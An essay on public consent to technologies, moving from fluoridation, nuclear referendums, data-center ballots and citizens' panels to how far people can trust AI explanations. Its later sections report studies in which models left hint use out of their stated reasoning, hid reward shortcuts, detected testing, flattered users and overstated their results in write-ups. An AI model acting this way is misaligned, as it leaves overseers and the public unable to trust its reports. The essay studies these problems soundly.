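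The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky had a better explanation for the swing. He thought voters were confused because they heard people with impressive titles contradict one another and could not tell which body had more authority, so they chose what seemed the safe course. The American Dental Association (2025), which supports fluoridation, likewise attributes defeats partly to the difficulty of judging scientific information in a heated campaign, along with low turnout and a lack of money. Sapolsky's explanation also makes the voters seem fairly sensible, since a person who cannot tell which expert is right has some reason to wait, and a town that votes no can add fluoride later.

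The largest study, *The Politics of Community Conflict* (Crain, Katz and Rosenthal, 1969), examined how more than 700 cities decided whether to fluoridate their water. Cities whose governments gave residents little say were the most likely to adopt fluoridation. Where residents could take part more easily, referendums and defeats were both more likely, and the study concluded that broad participation meant defeat for fluoridation. The most educated communities had the most trouble adopting it, which counts against the theory about powerlessness, though a pattern among cities may not hold among the people in them.

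Martin objects that nearly all this research assumed fluoridation was right, and therefore that only opposition to it needed explaining. The research also mostly ignored the minority of scientists who opposed fluoridation. Martin also treats scientific knowledge as something people negotiate, but his objection doesn't depend on this view. A voter could accept everything dentists said about teeth and still think a town should not medicate everyone through the water supply when parents could give their children fluoride tablets.

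Few of these decisions were final. Portland, Oregon, approved fluoride in 1978 but repealed the decision in 1980, before adding any. *San Antonio's Battle Over Fluoridation*, by Scudder and Spitzer, describes that city's 1985 referendum campaign. San Antonio had another in 2000, when voters approved fluoride. Voters in Salt Lake County also approved it in 2000, but Utah's legislature banned it statewide in 2025.

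### Austria votes on a finished reactor

On 5 November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, which it had already built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. On a turnout of 64.1%, 50.5% voted no, a majority of 30,068 out of nearly 3.2 million votes.

The government had first tried to inform people, on the theory that they objected because they knew too little. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, describes public evenings from 1976 at which experts set out the arguments on both sides. Opponents filled the halls and accused the experts of working for the nuclear lobby. They got national press coverage and used the evenings to recruit. The campaign probably spread information, but it also gave a scattered movement a place to meet.

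The result is clearer than what the voters were deciding. The ballot wording, preserved in a town's records (Stadtamt Pregarten, *Volksabstimmungen*, 2020), combined a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy with the start of a single plant, Zwentendorf. Someone who favoured nuclear power but thought Zwentendorf unsafe had to accept both or reject both. The main opposition party, the conservative ÖVP, held a similar position. It supported nuclear power in principle but said the safety questions were still open.

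Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, then hinted that he might resign if he lost. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, says the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition. Bayer thinks the ÖVP decided the outcome by not asking its supporters to vote yes, because many who favoured nuclear power stayed at home.

Many Austrians believe that Kreisky's hint caused the no vote by tempting his opponents to vote against him. An anti-nuclear campaigner disputes this in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, citing a 1980 survey of 1,500 people in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. But 51.4% of those certain to vote again were in favour. The pollsters thought that many Social Democrats opposed the plant but would rather abstain than defy their party. If so, loyalty to Kreisky had helped the yes side. The survey is inconclusive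 because its margin of error was about 2.5 points and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident could have changed people's minds since the referendum.

Still, the decision lasted. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. In March 1985 the Social Democrats failed to get a second referendum, and the owners agreed to liquidate the company. The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended the argument. According to *After the referendum*, a history on the Zwentendorf plant's website, the project cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. In Maine, by contrast, the company kept its transmission line because it had built enough of it before the vote. Austrians showed that a public can refuse even a finished plant if it is willing to pay for the loss and the country has other sources of power.

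### Three ways for Sweden to give up nuclear power

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and gave voters three options. The official count is in Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980).

| | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Use up to 12, then phase them out | Use up to 12, then phase them out | Close the 6 in service and start no others |
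| Deadline | None | None | Ten years |
| Ownership of nuclear plants | Not mentioned | National and local government | Not mentioned |
| Share of the vote | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

Another 3.3% cast blank ballots, and turnout was 75.6%.

All three options ended nuclear power, so voters who wanted to keep it indefinitely had no option that matched their view. A government could report that 96.7% of voters had chosen to give it up. It could also report that 58% had agreed to let the number of reactors in service double first, from six to the twelve allowed under alternatives 1 and 2.

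Alternatives 1 and 2 had the same text on the front of the ballot. Alternative 2 added a list on the back that included saving energy, protecting the weakest groups and putting power plants in public hands, which the conservative Moderate Party could not accept. Splitting one answer in two nearly changed the apparent winner, because alternative 2 beat alternative 3, the plan for quick closure, by 22,433 votes. If slightly more people had moved from alternative 2 to alternative 1, the campaign for alternative 3 could have claimed victory with under 39%, although most voters had chosen slower plans.

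Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power was advisory. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing all reactors, a date that had not been on any ballot, and later governments abandoned it. Politicians forced only two reactors to close. Owners shut four more, mainly because the reactors were losing money, and the remaining six now supply about 30% of the country's electricity. The current policy is to build more. A Swede who voted in 1980 could fairly say that she never authorized new reactors, but most of today's voters were children or not yet born at the time.

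Voters can also mistakenly vote against what they want. In February 1979 the Swiss narrowly rejected, by 965,927 votes to 920,480, an initiative that would have required local voters' approval for nuclear plants. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, reports a survey in which about 15% of those who voted no thought they had voted against building nuclear plants. They could have avoided this mistake without knowing any physics if they had understood what a no vote would do. If that share held across the country, about 145,000 people made the mistake, more than three times the margin. Some yes voters may have made the opposite mistake, and the initiative also needed a majority of cantons, so it might have failed anyway.

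### Taiwan and the voters who stayed at home

Taiwan's last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025 when its licence expired. On 23 August, voters considered whether it should resume operating if the regulator first confirmed that it was safe (Focus Taiwan, *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated*, 2025). The count was 4,341,432 in favour and 1,511,693 against. The election-tracking organization IFES (2025) puts the yes vote at 74.2% of valid votes.

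The proposal failed because it needed the support of a quarter of all eligible voters, or 5,000,523 people, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taiwan's nuclear referendum falls short*. Turnout was only 29.5%, so it won the support of just 21.7% of eligible voters. Such a threshold stops a small, keen minority from deciding for everyone, but it also lets opponents win by staying at home, so the 74% vote in favour probably overstates how popular the plant was. Some people were also tired of voting. The referendum came less than a month after a major recall election, as Li, Ho and Chen note in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*.

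The condition in the question also makes the yes votes hard to interpret. A voter who agreed that the plant should run if the regulator found it safe had not judged its safety herself, and might have thought the regulator would never approve it. She was agreeing to let the regulator decide, which is delegation in Robert Dahl's sense if she could still take the decision back.

The result settled little. *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor* (Dalton, 2025) reports that Taiwan's president said afterwards that the country might reconsider nuclear power if it proved safe. Within months, the state power company was working on plans to restart the plant.

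### The votes on data centers

No electorate seems to have voted on whether anyone should build advanced AI. The nearest thing so far came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on the data centers that run it. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, all proposing some kind of restriction. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

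People gave mostly local reasons. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports anger about electricity bills, water and air pollution. An organizer in northern Florida said utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes similar anger in Texas, where data centers were an issue in the state elections. The complaint there was about money, since a sales tax exemption for data centers could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion while rural schools were closing.

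Voters could understand these things without knowing how a language model works. They could look at an electricity bill or ask where the cooling water would come from. As decisions about who should bear the burdens of a building, the votes were probably better informed than most referendums on nuclear power.

The data center votes are much harder to read as verdicts on AI. Data centers also run social media and streaming television, and a resident who uses a chatbot every day could vote against having a data center next door. A no vote in one town may only move the building to another. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns. Some people surely voted no because they fear AI itself and had no other way to vote against it, but the results don't distinguish them from people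 who were worried about their wells.

Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected data centers, but this is not an estimate of national opinion, because residents rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and the votes therefore tended to take place where opponents had already organized. If all 41 had gone the other way, the towns would have accepted some buildings, but nobody could reasonably have called that consent to whatever the companies trained inside.

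### What polls ask about AI

A poll can ask about AI directly and reach people in towns where nobody has started a petition. In spring 2025 Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults from its randomly recruited panel. Of these, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked to choose between two policies, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.

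The second question is better because hardly anyone opposes safety when it involves no trade-off. But "more slowly" could mean a month or twenty years, and people who support rules may want different ones.

An autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, found that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI given such proof with people who would refuse it even then. Those in the first group would be agreeing under a condition, much like yes voters in Taiwan, and would still have to decide whose proof to believe.

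Respondents to either poll may have been hearing the question for the first time, and their answers were not binding. An official can learn from polls like these that she should not presume consent, but a favourable poll would not authorize her to act.

### A city decides about recombinant DNA

Most people have not thought about the question, and panels try to deal with that. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments with recombinant DNA, in which biologists join genes from different organisms. Some Harvard scientists objected. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, talked about Frankenstein and held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended.

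The city manager then appointed an advisory board of residents. They included a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a doctor and a man who sold heating oil, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. He picked them himself rather than by lot, so they were not a representative sample. Over about four months they spent more than 100 hours on the subject, hearing scientists from both sides and staging a mock trial in which each side questioned the other.

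In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal safety guidelines, with extra local precautions such as a city oversight committee. The council put the main recommendations into law the next month. Cambridge extended its rules to companies in 1981 and still has a biosafety committee. The city also became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Companies may have liked having settled rules, though being next to Harvard and MIT must have mattered more.

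The panel's members learned enough molecular biology to see what the scientists disagreed about and which precautions would help if the pessimists were right. This took them over 100 hours, which no city could ask of every voter.

### 471 Koreans and two reactors

South Korea used a citizens' panel for a much larger decision, whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to stop work on the reactors, which were almost 30% complete. He let the panel decide instead, and his government promised to respect the result.

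The organizers surveyed about 20,000 people and drew 500 from those willing to take part, balancing the group by age, sex and opinion on the reactors. The participants studied material from both sides for about a month, then met for three days in October. All but 29 stayed to the end.

| | First survey | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
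| Undecided | 35.8% | Not offered in the final question |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by 22.9 points, and opposition rose by 12.9. Participants' average score on an eight-question quiz rose from 2.8 to 6.0. They had also heard about sunk costs, jobs and electricity prices, so the higher scores don't show that knowledge made them favour the reactors.

The panel also answered a second question, about nuclear power in general, and 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use. The panel thus favored finishing these two reactors and then moving away from nuclear power. Austrian voters could not express such a view in 1978, because one question covered both the plant and the policy.

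Moon's government followed both answers. Construction resumed, and the nuclear phase-out continued until a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, dropped it in 2022. The panel's decision about the reactors lasted partly because it was hard to undo once the concrete was in place.

A national sample also gives little weight to people who live near the reactors. Ulsan, where the reactors stand, has a little over 2% of South Korea's population, so a proportional panel of 471 would include about eleven people from the city. As Taebi points out about wind parks, a broad public can approve something that mostly burdens a few people. The organizers could have added more local people, but then the panel would no longer have been representative of the country.

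### Juries that chose between accuracy and explanation

In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, and researchers in Manchester held two citizens' juries on a question closer to AI-run systems. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. One was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully, another was right 85% of the time and explained them partially, and the third was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

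Panel members favoured accuracy over explanation for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. They valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, who published the results in 2021, suggest that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals assume.

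The jurors wanted accuracy where a mistake could kill and where greater accuracy would make services more efficient. They wanted explanations so that rejected applicants could do better next time and people could spot bias. Their choices also make sense because accuracy is easier to check in medicine than in hiring. Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had a stroke, so they can check a claim of 95% accuracy. It's much harder to find out whether an employer turned down the best applicant, and the accuracy figure then depends on what somebody counts as a good hire.

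An AI that runs a power supply would do both kinds of work. Engineers can measure whether it kept the frequency steady, but not whether it was right to cut off one district before another. Jurors might accept an unexplained system for the first task and refuse it for the second, but they were not asked about this. They also had to take the three accuracy figures as given, while a real voter would first have to decide whether to believe the company.

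More recent panels have dealt with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with Meta, Microsoft and several other companies, held an online deliberation with several hundred people in the United States and India. Participants were fairly comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks, but more cautious about medicine and money, where they wanted people to be able to check or overrule the agent. This broadly fits the British jurors' views on jobs and offenders but not on strokes, perhaps because an agent acts, while a diagnostic system only advises. The companies helped to organize the forum and had no duty to follow its advice, so it is closer to careful market research than to authorization.

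### Whether a panel can stand for the public

A panel drawn by lot can claim to speak for the public because it resembles the public. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues, most fully in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), that deliberation destroys this resemblance. The members learn things, change their minds and end up thinking differently from everyone else, as the organizers intended. If the panel then decides for the country, everyone else has to obey a view they don't share and had no chance to reach for themselves, which Lafont calls blind deference.

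She adds that trusting the panel does not solve the problem. A Korean who opposed the reactors could believe that all 471 members were honest and well informed, and still not know whether she would have joined the 59.5% or the 40.5% after three days of discussion. If the disagreement was partly about values, she should perhaps follow the minority's judgment.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed this kind of panel, replies that it shows what the public would think if it could consider the question under good conditions. With a large enough random sample, the panel gives a reasonable estimate. But this is a form of hypothetical consent, so Ronald Dworkin's objection applies. The fact that the public would have approved two reactors after a month of study does not mean that it authorized them.

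A better reply is that people also defer to parliaments, whose members learn things that most voters don't know. Lafont can answer that voters can vote out a parliament, whereas a panel disbands after it reports. This answer is weaker when an elected body makes the final decision, as in Cambridge, where the board advised and the council passed the law. Moon's promise to respect the panel's result came closer to what Lafont objects to, though his government remained responsible for the decision and voters could punish his party for it.

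Lafont would keep panels, which she thinks citizens can use to challenge a government or to find out where their own opinions might change if they knew more. Oregon has tried something like this since 2010. About two dozen randomly chosen voters spend several days studying a ballot measure, and the state prints their one-page statement in the guide it sends to every household. In experiments, people who read a statement knew more about the measure afterwards. Voters are still free to disagree with the panel, and in 2010 about 57% of them passed a measure on longer prison sentences that the panel had opposed by 21 to 3.

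## Relying on explanations that only an AI can give

People who cannot judge a technology themselves have to judge whoever explains it to them, as voters did in the American fluoridation campaigns. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layperson can sometimes have good reason to trust one expert over another, if she looks at the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, and the experts' credentials, interests and track records. He had human experts in mind, but when an AI runs the power supply, perhaps only another AI can explain what it did.

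### Five tests of an expert

A layperson usually cannot check an expert's argument, because much of it consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can establish. But she can watch two experts debate, and if one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this test delicate, since a quick and smooth reply may show only that the expert has had coaching. The test is even more delicate with an AI, which can produce a fluent answer to any objection in seconds, even when the objection is correct.

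Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's word. Copies of one AI model are like these followers, so even if a company runs a million copies, their agreement adds little to one copy's answer.

Credentials show that established experts have examined someone and found her competent. Companies and regulators can examine an AI too, often more thoroughly than a university examines a student. But a company can replace the model behind an AI explainer overnight, whereas a doctor is still the same person after her exams. Joe Needham and colleagues also showed in 2025 that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, so they might behave differently at other times. Examiners also have to know the subject, so if only AIs understand how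 the power supply works, only AIs can test another AI's knowledge of it.

To show why interests matter, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A voter can find out who pays for the AI that explains the grid, and she should be more sceptical if it is the utility. She will find it harder to learn what the AI's training rewarded. Models that learn from users' ratings tend to agree with the user, even if their maker never wanted this. An AI could give each voter the explanation she would most like to hear, whereas an engineer at a public hearing gives everyone the same one.

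Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and this test also applies best to AI. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with training can work out whether it is right, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. People can check an AI's forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand in the same way, and much sooner.

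Disasters are too rare for this to work well. If blackouts happen at random, a grid would have to run for about 60 years without one before anyone could be 95% confident that they average less than one every 20 years. (At exactly that rate, the chance of none in 60 years is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%.) No model will stay in service that long, though engineers can learn something from simulations and other grids.

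A good record is also evidence about the AI's decisions, not its explanations. Suppose the AI cuts power to a district and says this was to protect an overloaded transformer. If the rest of the region keeps its power, the decision looks sound, but the AI may have made it for another reason. The British jurors who accepted an unexplained system for diagnosing strokes were relying on its track record.

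### Checking and relearning

People depend weakly on an AI's explanation if they can check what the AI found or learn it themselves, even if that takes months, and strongly if they can do neither. Most of the clearest recent examples of weak dependence come from mathematics and computer science.

One example concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with many yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three choices to come out a certain way, and the task is to find out whether all the conditions can hold at once. With 100 choices, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that even the cleverest method would need about 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for n choices, where c is some fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra choices would double the work.

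The hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, found the core of a faster method on 16 October 2026 with no human input. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 26 October that its model had also refuted the hypothesis. The online record of Anthropic's paper lists the text as primarily AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts".

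People soon understood more. On 28 October the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler one. Fortnow had not checked OpenAI's proof himself but considered the hypothesis "toast". He had good grounds by Goldman's tests, because a computer had checked the proof, models from two companies had separately refuted the hypothesis, and specialists with long track records had reworked the argument.

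A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. He never fully understood some other famous results, and for those he trusts their authors and the people he hopes have read them. Mathematicians therefore already relied on one another's word before AI, but someone could usually answer questions about a proof.

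Even people who are sure a theorem is true can misjudge what follows from it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that a puzzle needs about 2<sup>131071</sup> choices and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits, before OpenAI's method does anything except try every combination. The method overturned a theory on which many other results depended, but it won't solve any puzzle faster on any computer people could build. A voter who heard only that AI had solved a famously hard problem might well have worried that her bank account was no longer secure.

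Weak dependence on AI for each result can also add up to strong dependence for all of them. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in one night in October. A specialist could learn any one of them, but if each takes months to learn and AI produces hundreds at a time, people won't understand most of what AI has found.

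STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has already met this problem. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 meeting, every paper must come with a video of an author explaining the work, which should run 20 to 30 minutes according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. AI may help with the slides, but an author must appear in the video and give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk. The rule gives each result at least one person who claims to understand it. A recording is still a weak test, since nobody can interrupt to ask a question and an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote.

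Strong dependence is harder to establish, because people may not have tried hard enough to learn. AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself chess, played in ways that surprised experts. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had extracted some of its ideas and chosen positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied the positions and got better at solving similar ones.

In 2018 researchers at Google reported that an AI could usually tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists had not known was possible. The researchers could check its answers against patients' records, but they could not say which features of the image it was using. An AI that runs a power grid might likewise find a pattern in millions of measurements that predicts which line will fail. Engineers could confirm that its warnings were accurate and still depend heavily on the AI to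 explain them.

### Trusting a checker instead of the author

People can sometimes rely safely on a proof that nobody has read. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof as computer code, and a component called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect. If it is sound, it rejects any proof with a false step, whether or not the author is honest or human. The reader still has to trust the kernel and understand the statement being proved.

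A proof can be far longer than the statement it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem states in one line that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof is 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days. That version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

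The weak point is usually the statement being proved. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) warns that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalized. Another commenter thinks a wrongly coded statement is more likely than a bug in Lean. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something unexpected. Szeider checked the statement of OpenAI's result on 3-SAT and found that it expresses the intended result, though for a slightly slower method than the one in the paper.

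A statement can also be true and useless. Suppose a utility proves that no hospital loses power when the grid's frequency is both above 51 Hz and below 49 Hz. The kernel would accept the proof because the frequency can never be both. A voter could spot the trick if someone translated the statement into plain language, even if she knew nothing about the AI or the proof.

Proof checking works for software as well as mathematics. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing covers only the inputs tried. Claude proved that the test programs would not crash on any input up to a certain size.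 The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantees are limited to 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, argues that people who publish verified code should state exactly what they proved and what they assumed. Someone who hears only that AI has "proved the software secure" will expect far more than these proofs guarantee.

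A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A library that turned every photograph upside down could pass a test for crashes. In Anthropic's project to verify existing software with AI, people had decided that crashes were worth ruling out and had written the fuzz tests. AI and other software did much of the rest. The project converted the tests into formal properties automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian. The report also describes a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, follows the published standard. Following the standard covers much more of the program's behavior than not crashing, and it could be proved because people had already agreed on what the standard was.

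People agree much less about what a power supply should do. "The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz" is easy to state, and almost everyone would want it, but "No district loses power unfairly" means little until someone decides whether a hospital comes before a factory, and whether a district that lost power last month should be spared this time. An AI could propose a hundred precise versions of that rule and prove things about each, but people would still have to choose one.

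People can also choose the wrong design for a system. Even a flawless proof that Spain's automatic defences matched their design would not have prevented the 2025 blackout, because engineers had designed them mainly for a different kind of failure.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Most explanations that an AI gives are ordinary sentences, which no proof checker can verify. They may be clear and plausible without accurately describing what produced the behaviour. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happened inside one Claude model when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

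Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often models that write out their reasoning before answering mention what influenced their answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was honest.

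They also trained models in six settings where a shortcut earned points for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

These results are from early 2025, and the hints were easy to use without thinking. When METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the written reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used them. Hard problems may therefore be safer in this respect than easy ones. But an AI that has to act within a second on a failing grid will not have time to write out much reasoning.

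The evidence from 2026 is mixed. William Walden reported in January that some reasoning models flatly denied using a hint, even when he asked them directly and had told them that hints were allowed. Harry Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in February, with a different test on 18 models and 7,000 questions. A second model tried to predict how an AI would answer a slightly altered question, for example about a similar patient of a different age. It tried first without the AI's explanation of its original answer and then with it. They measured the benefit like this:

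gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, its error rate falls from 20% to 15%, a gain of 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that an AI has some knowledge of itself that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

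An AI's explanations are therefore informative on average but unreliable in any one case. They may be good enough for an engineer who looks for patterns across hundreds of them, but they are much less useful to a person who wants to know why her district lost power on a particular night.

People's explanations of themselves are not always faithful either. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right and said they chose it for its quality. An AI's explanation is easier to test because investigators can run the AI again, whereas they can't recreate the exact conditions of a human operator's decision. If the AI says that it spared a district because of the hospital there, they can remove the hospital from the data and see whether the decision changes. But the test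 requires complete records and access to the model, and a citizen has neither unless someone provides them.

An AI can also misdescribe what it achieved. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one, designed by humans, that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could tell because it could measure the gain itself, so it relied little on the write-ups. If an AI reported that it had made a region's grid safer, and nobody could measure safety without another AI, a similar overstatement could go unnoticed.

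### Persuasion and the feeling of understanding

An inaccurate explanation does more harm if it is convincing. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, 19 AI models argued with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. The researchers then used an AI to check more than 466,000 factual claims the models had made, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of human fact-checkers.

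Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Falsehoods did not seem to persuade better than truths. Accuracy probably fell because a model that produces as many factual claims as possible runs out of accurate ones.

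This further undermines Goldman's test of arguments. A human expert who can cite 20 relevant facts in ten minutes usually knows the subject, so listeners have good reason to be impressed. With these models, the number of facts reflected their instructions. However, the participants had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas voters at home might close the chat window after two replies.

Persuasion can also make people better informed. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a cash incentive argued for one of the answers. Claude was more convincing. It raised people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones, so what people ended up believing depended mostly on which side it took.

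Explanations can affect how much people think they understand as well as what they believe. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested this with people who had no technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants studied tables showing how much each factor had raised or lowered an AI's individual predictions, then rated how well they understood the AI. After answering questions that required a grasp of how it behaved in general, they rated their understanding lower. They had shown the illusion of explanatory depth, since accurate explanations of a few individual predictions had left them feeling that they understood the whole system.

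Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. A utility that wanted to reassure its customers could, in good faith, publish long explanations of every decision its AI made, and many readers would trust those decisions more than they should.

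### Asking a second AI

A voter who doubts one AI's explanation can ask another. If a rival company's model gives the same account, she seems to have better reason to believe it. How much better depends on how independent the two models are. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second source's agreement counts as extra evidence only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

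Suppose an AI explainer endorses 90% of true accounts and 30% of false ones, and that before asking it she gave the utility's account an even chance of being true. Its endorsement makes the account three times as likely to be true as false (0.9 / 0.3), which is a probability of 75%. A second AI that also endorses the account changes this as follows, if it agrees with 90% of the first one's correct endorsements in the middle two rows:

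| Second AI | Share of the first one's mistakes it repeats | Odds that the account is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Independent | 30% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Trained alike | 75% | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| A copy | 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Language models seem to be trained much alike, even when different companies build them. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. Companies train on much of the same text, and probably also on text that one another's models wrote. Explanations from the best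 models of three companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

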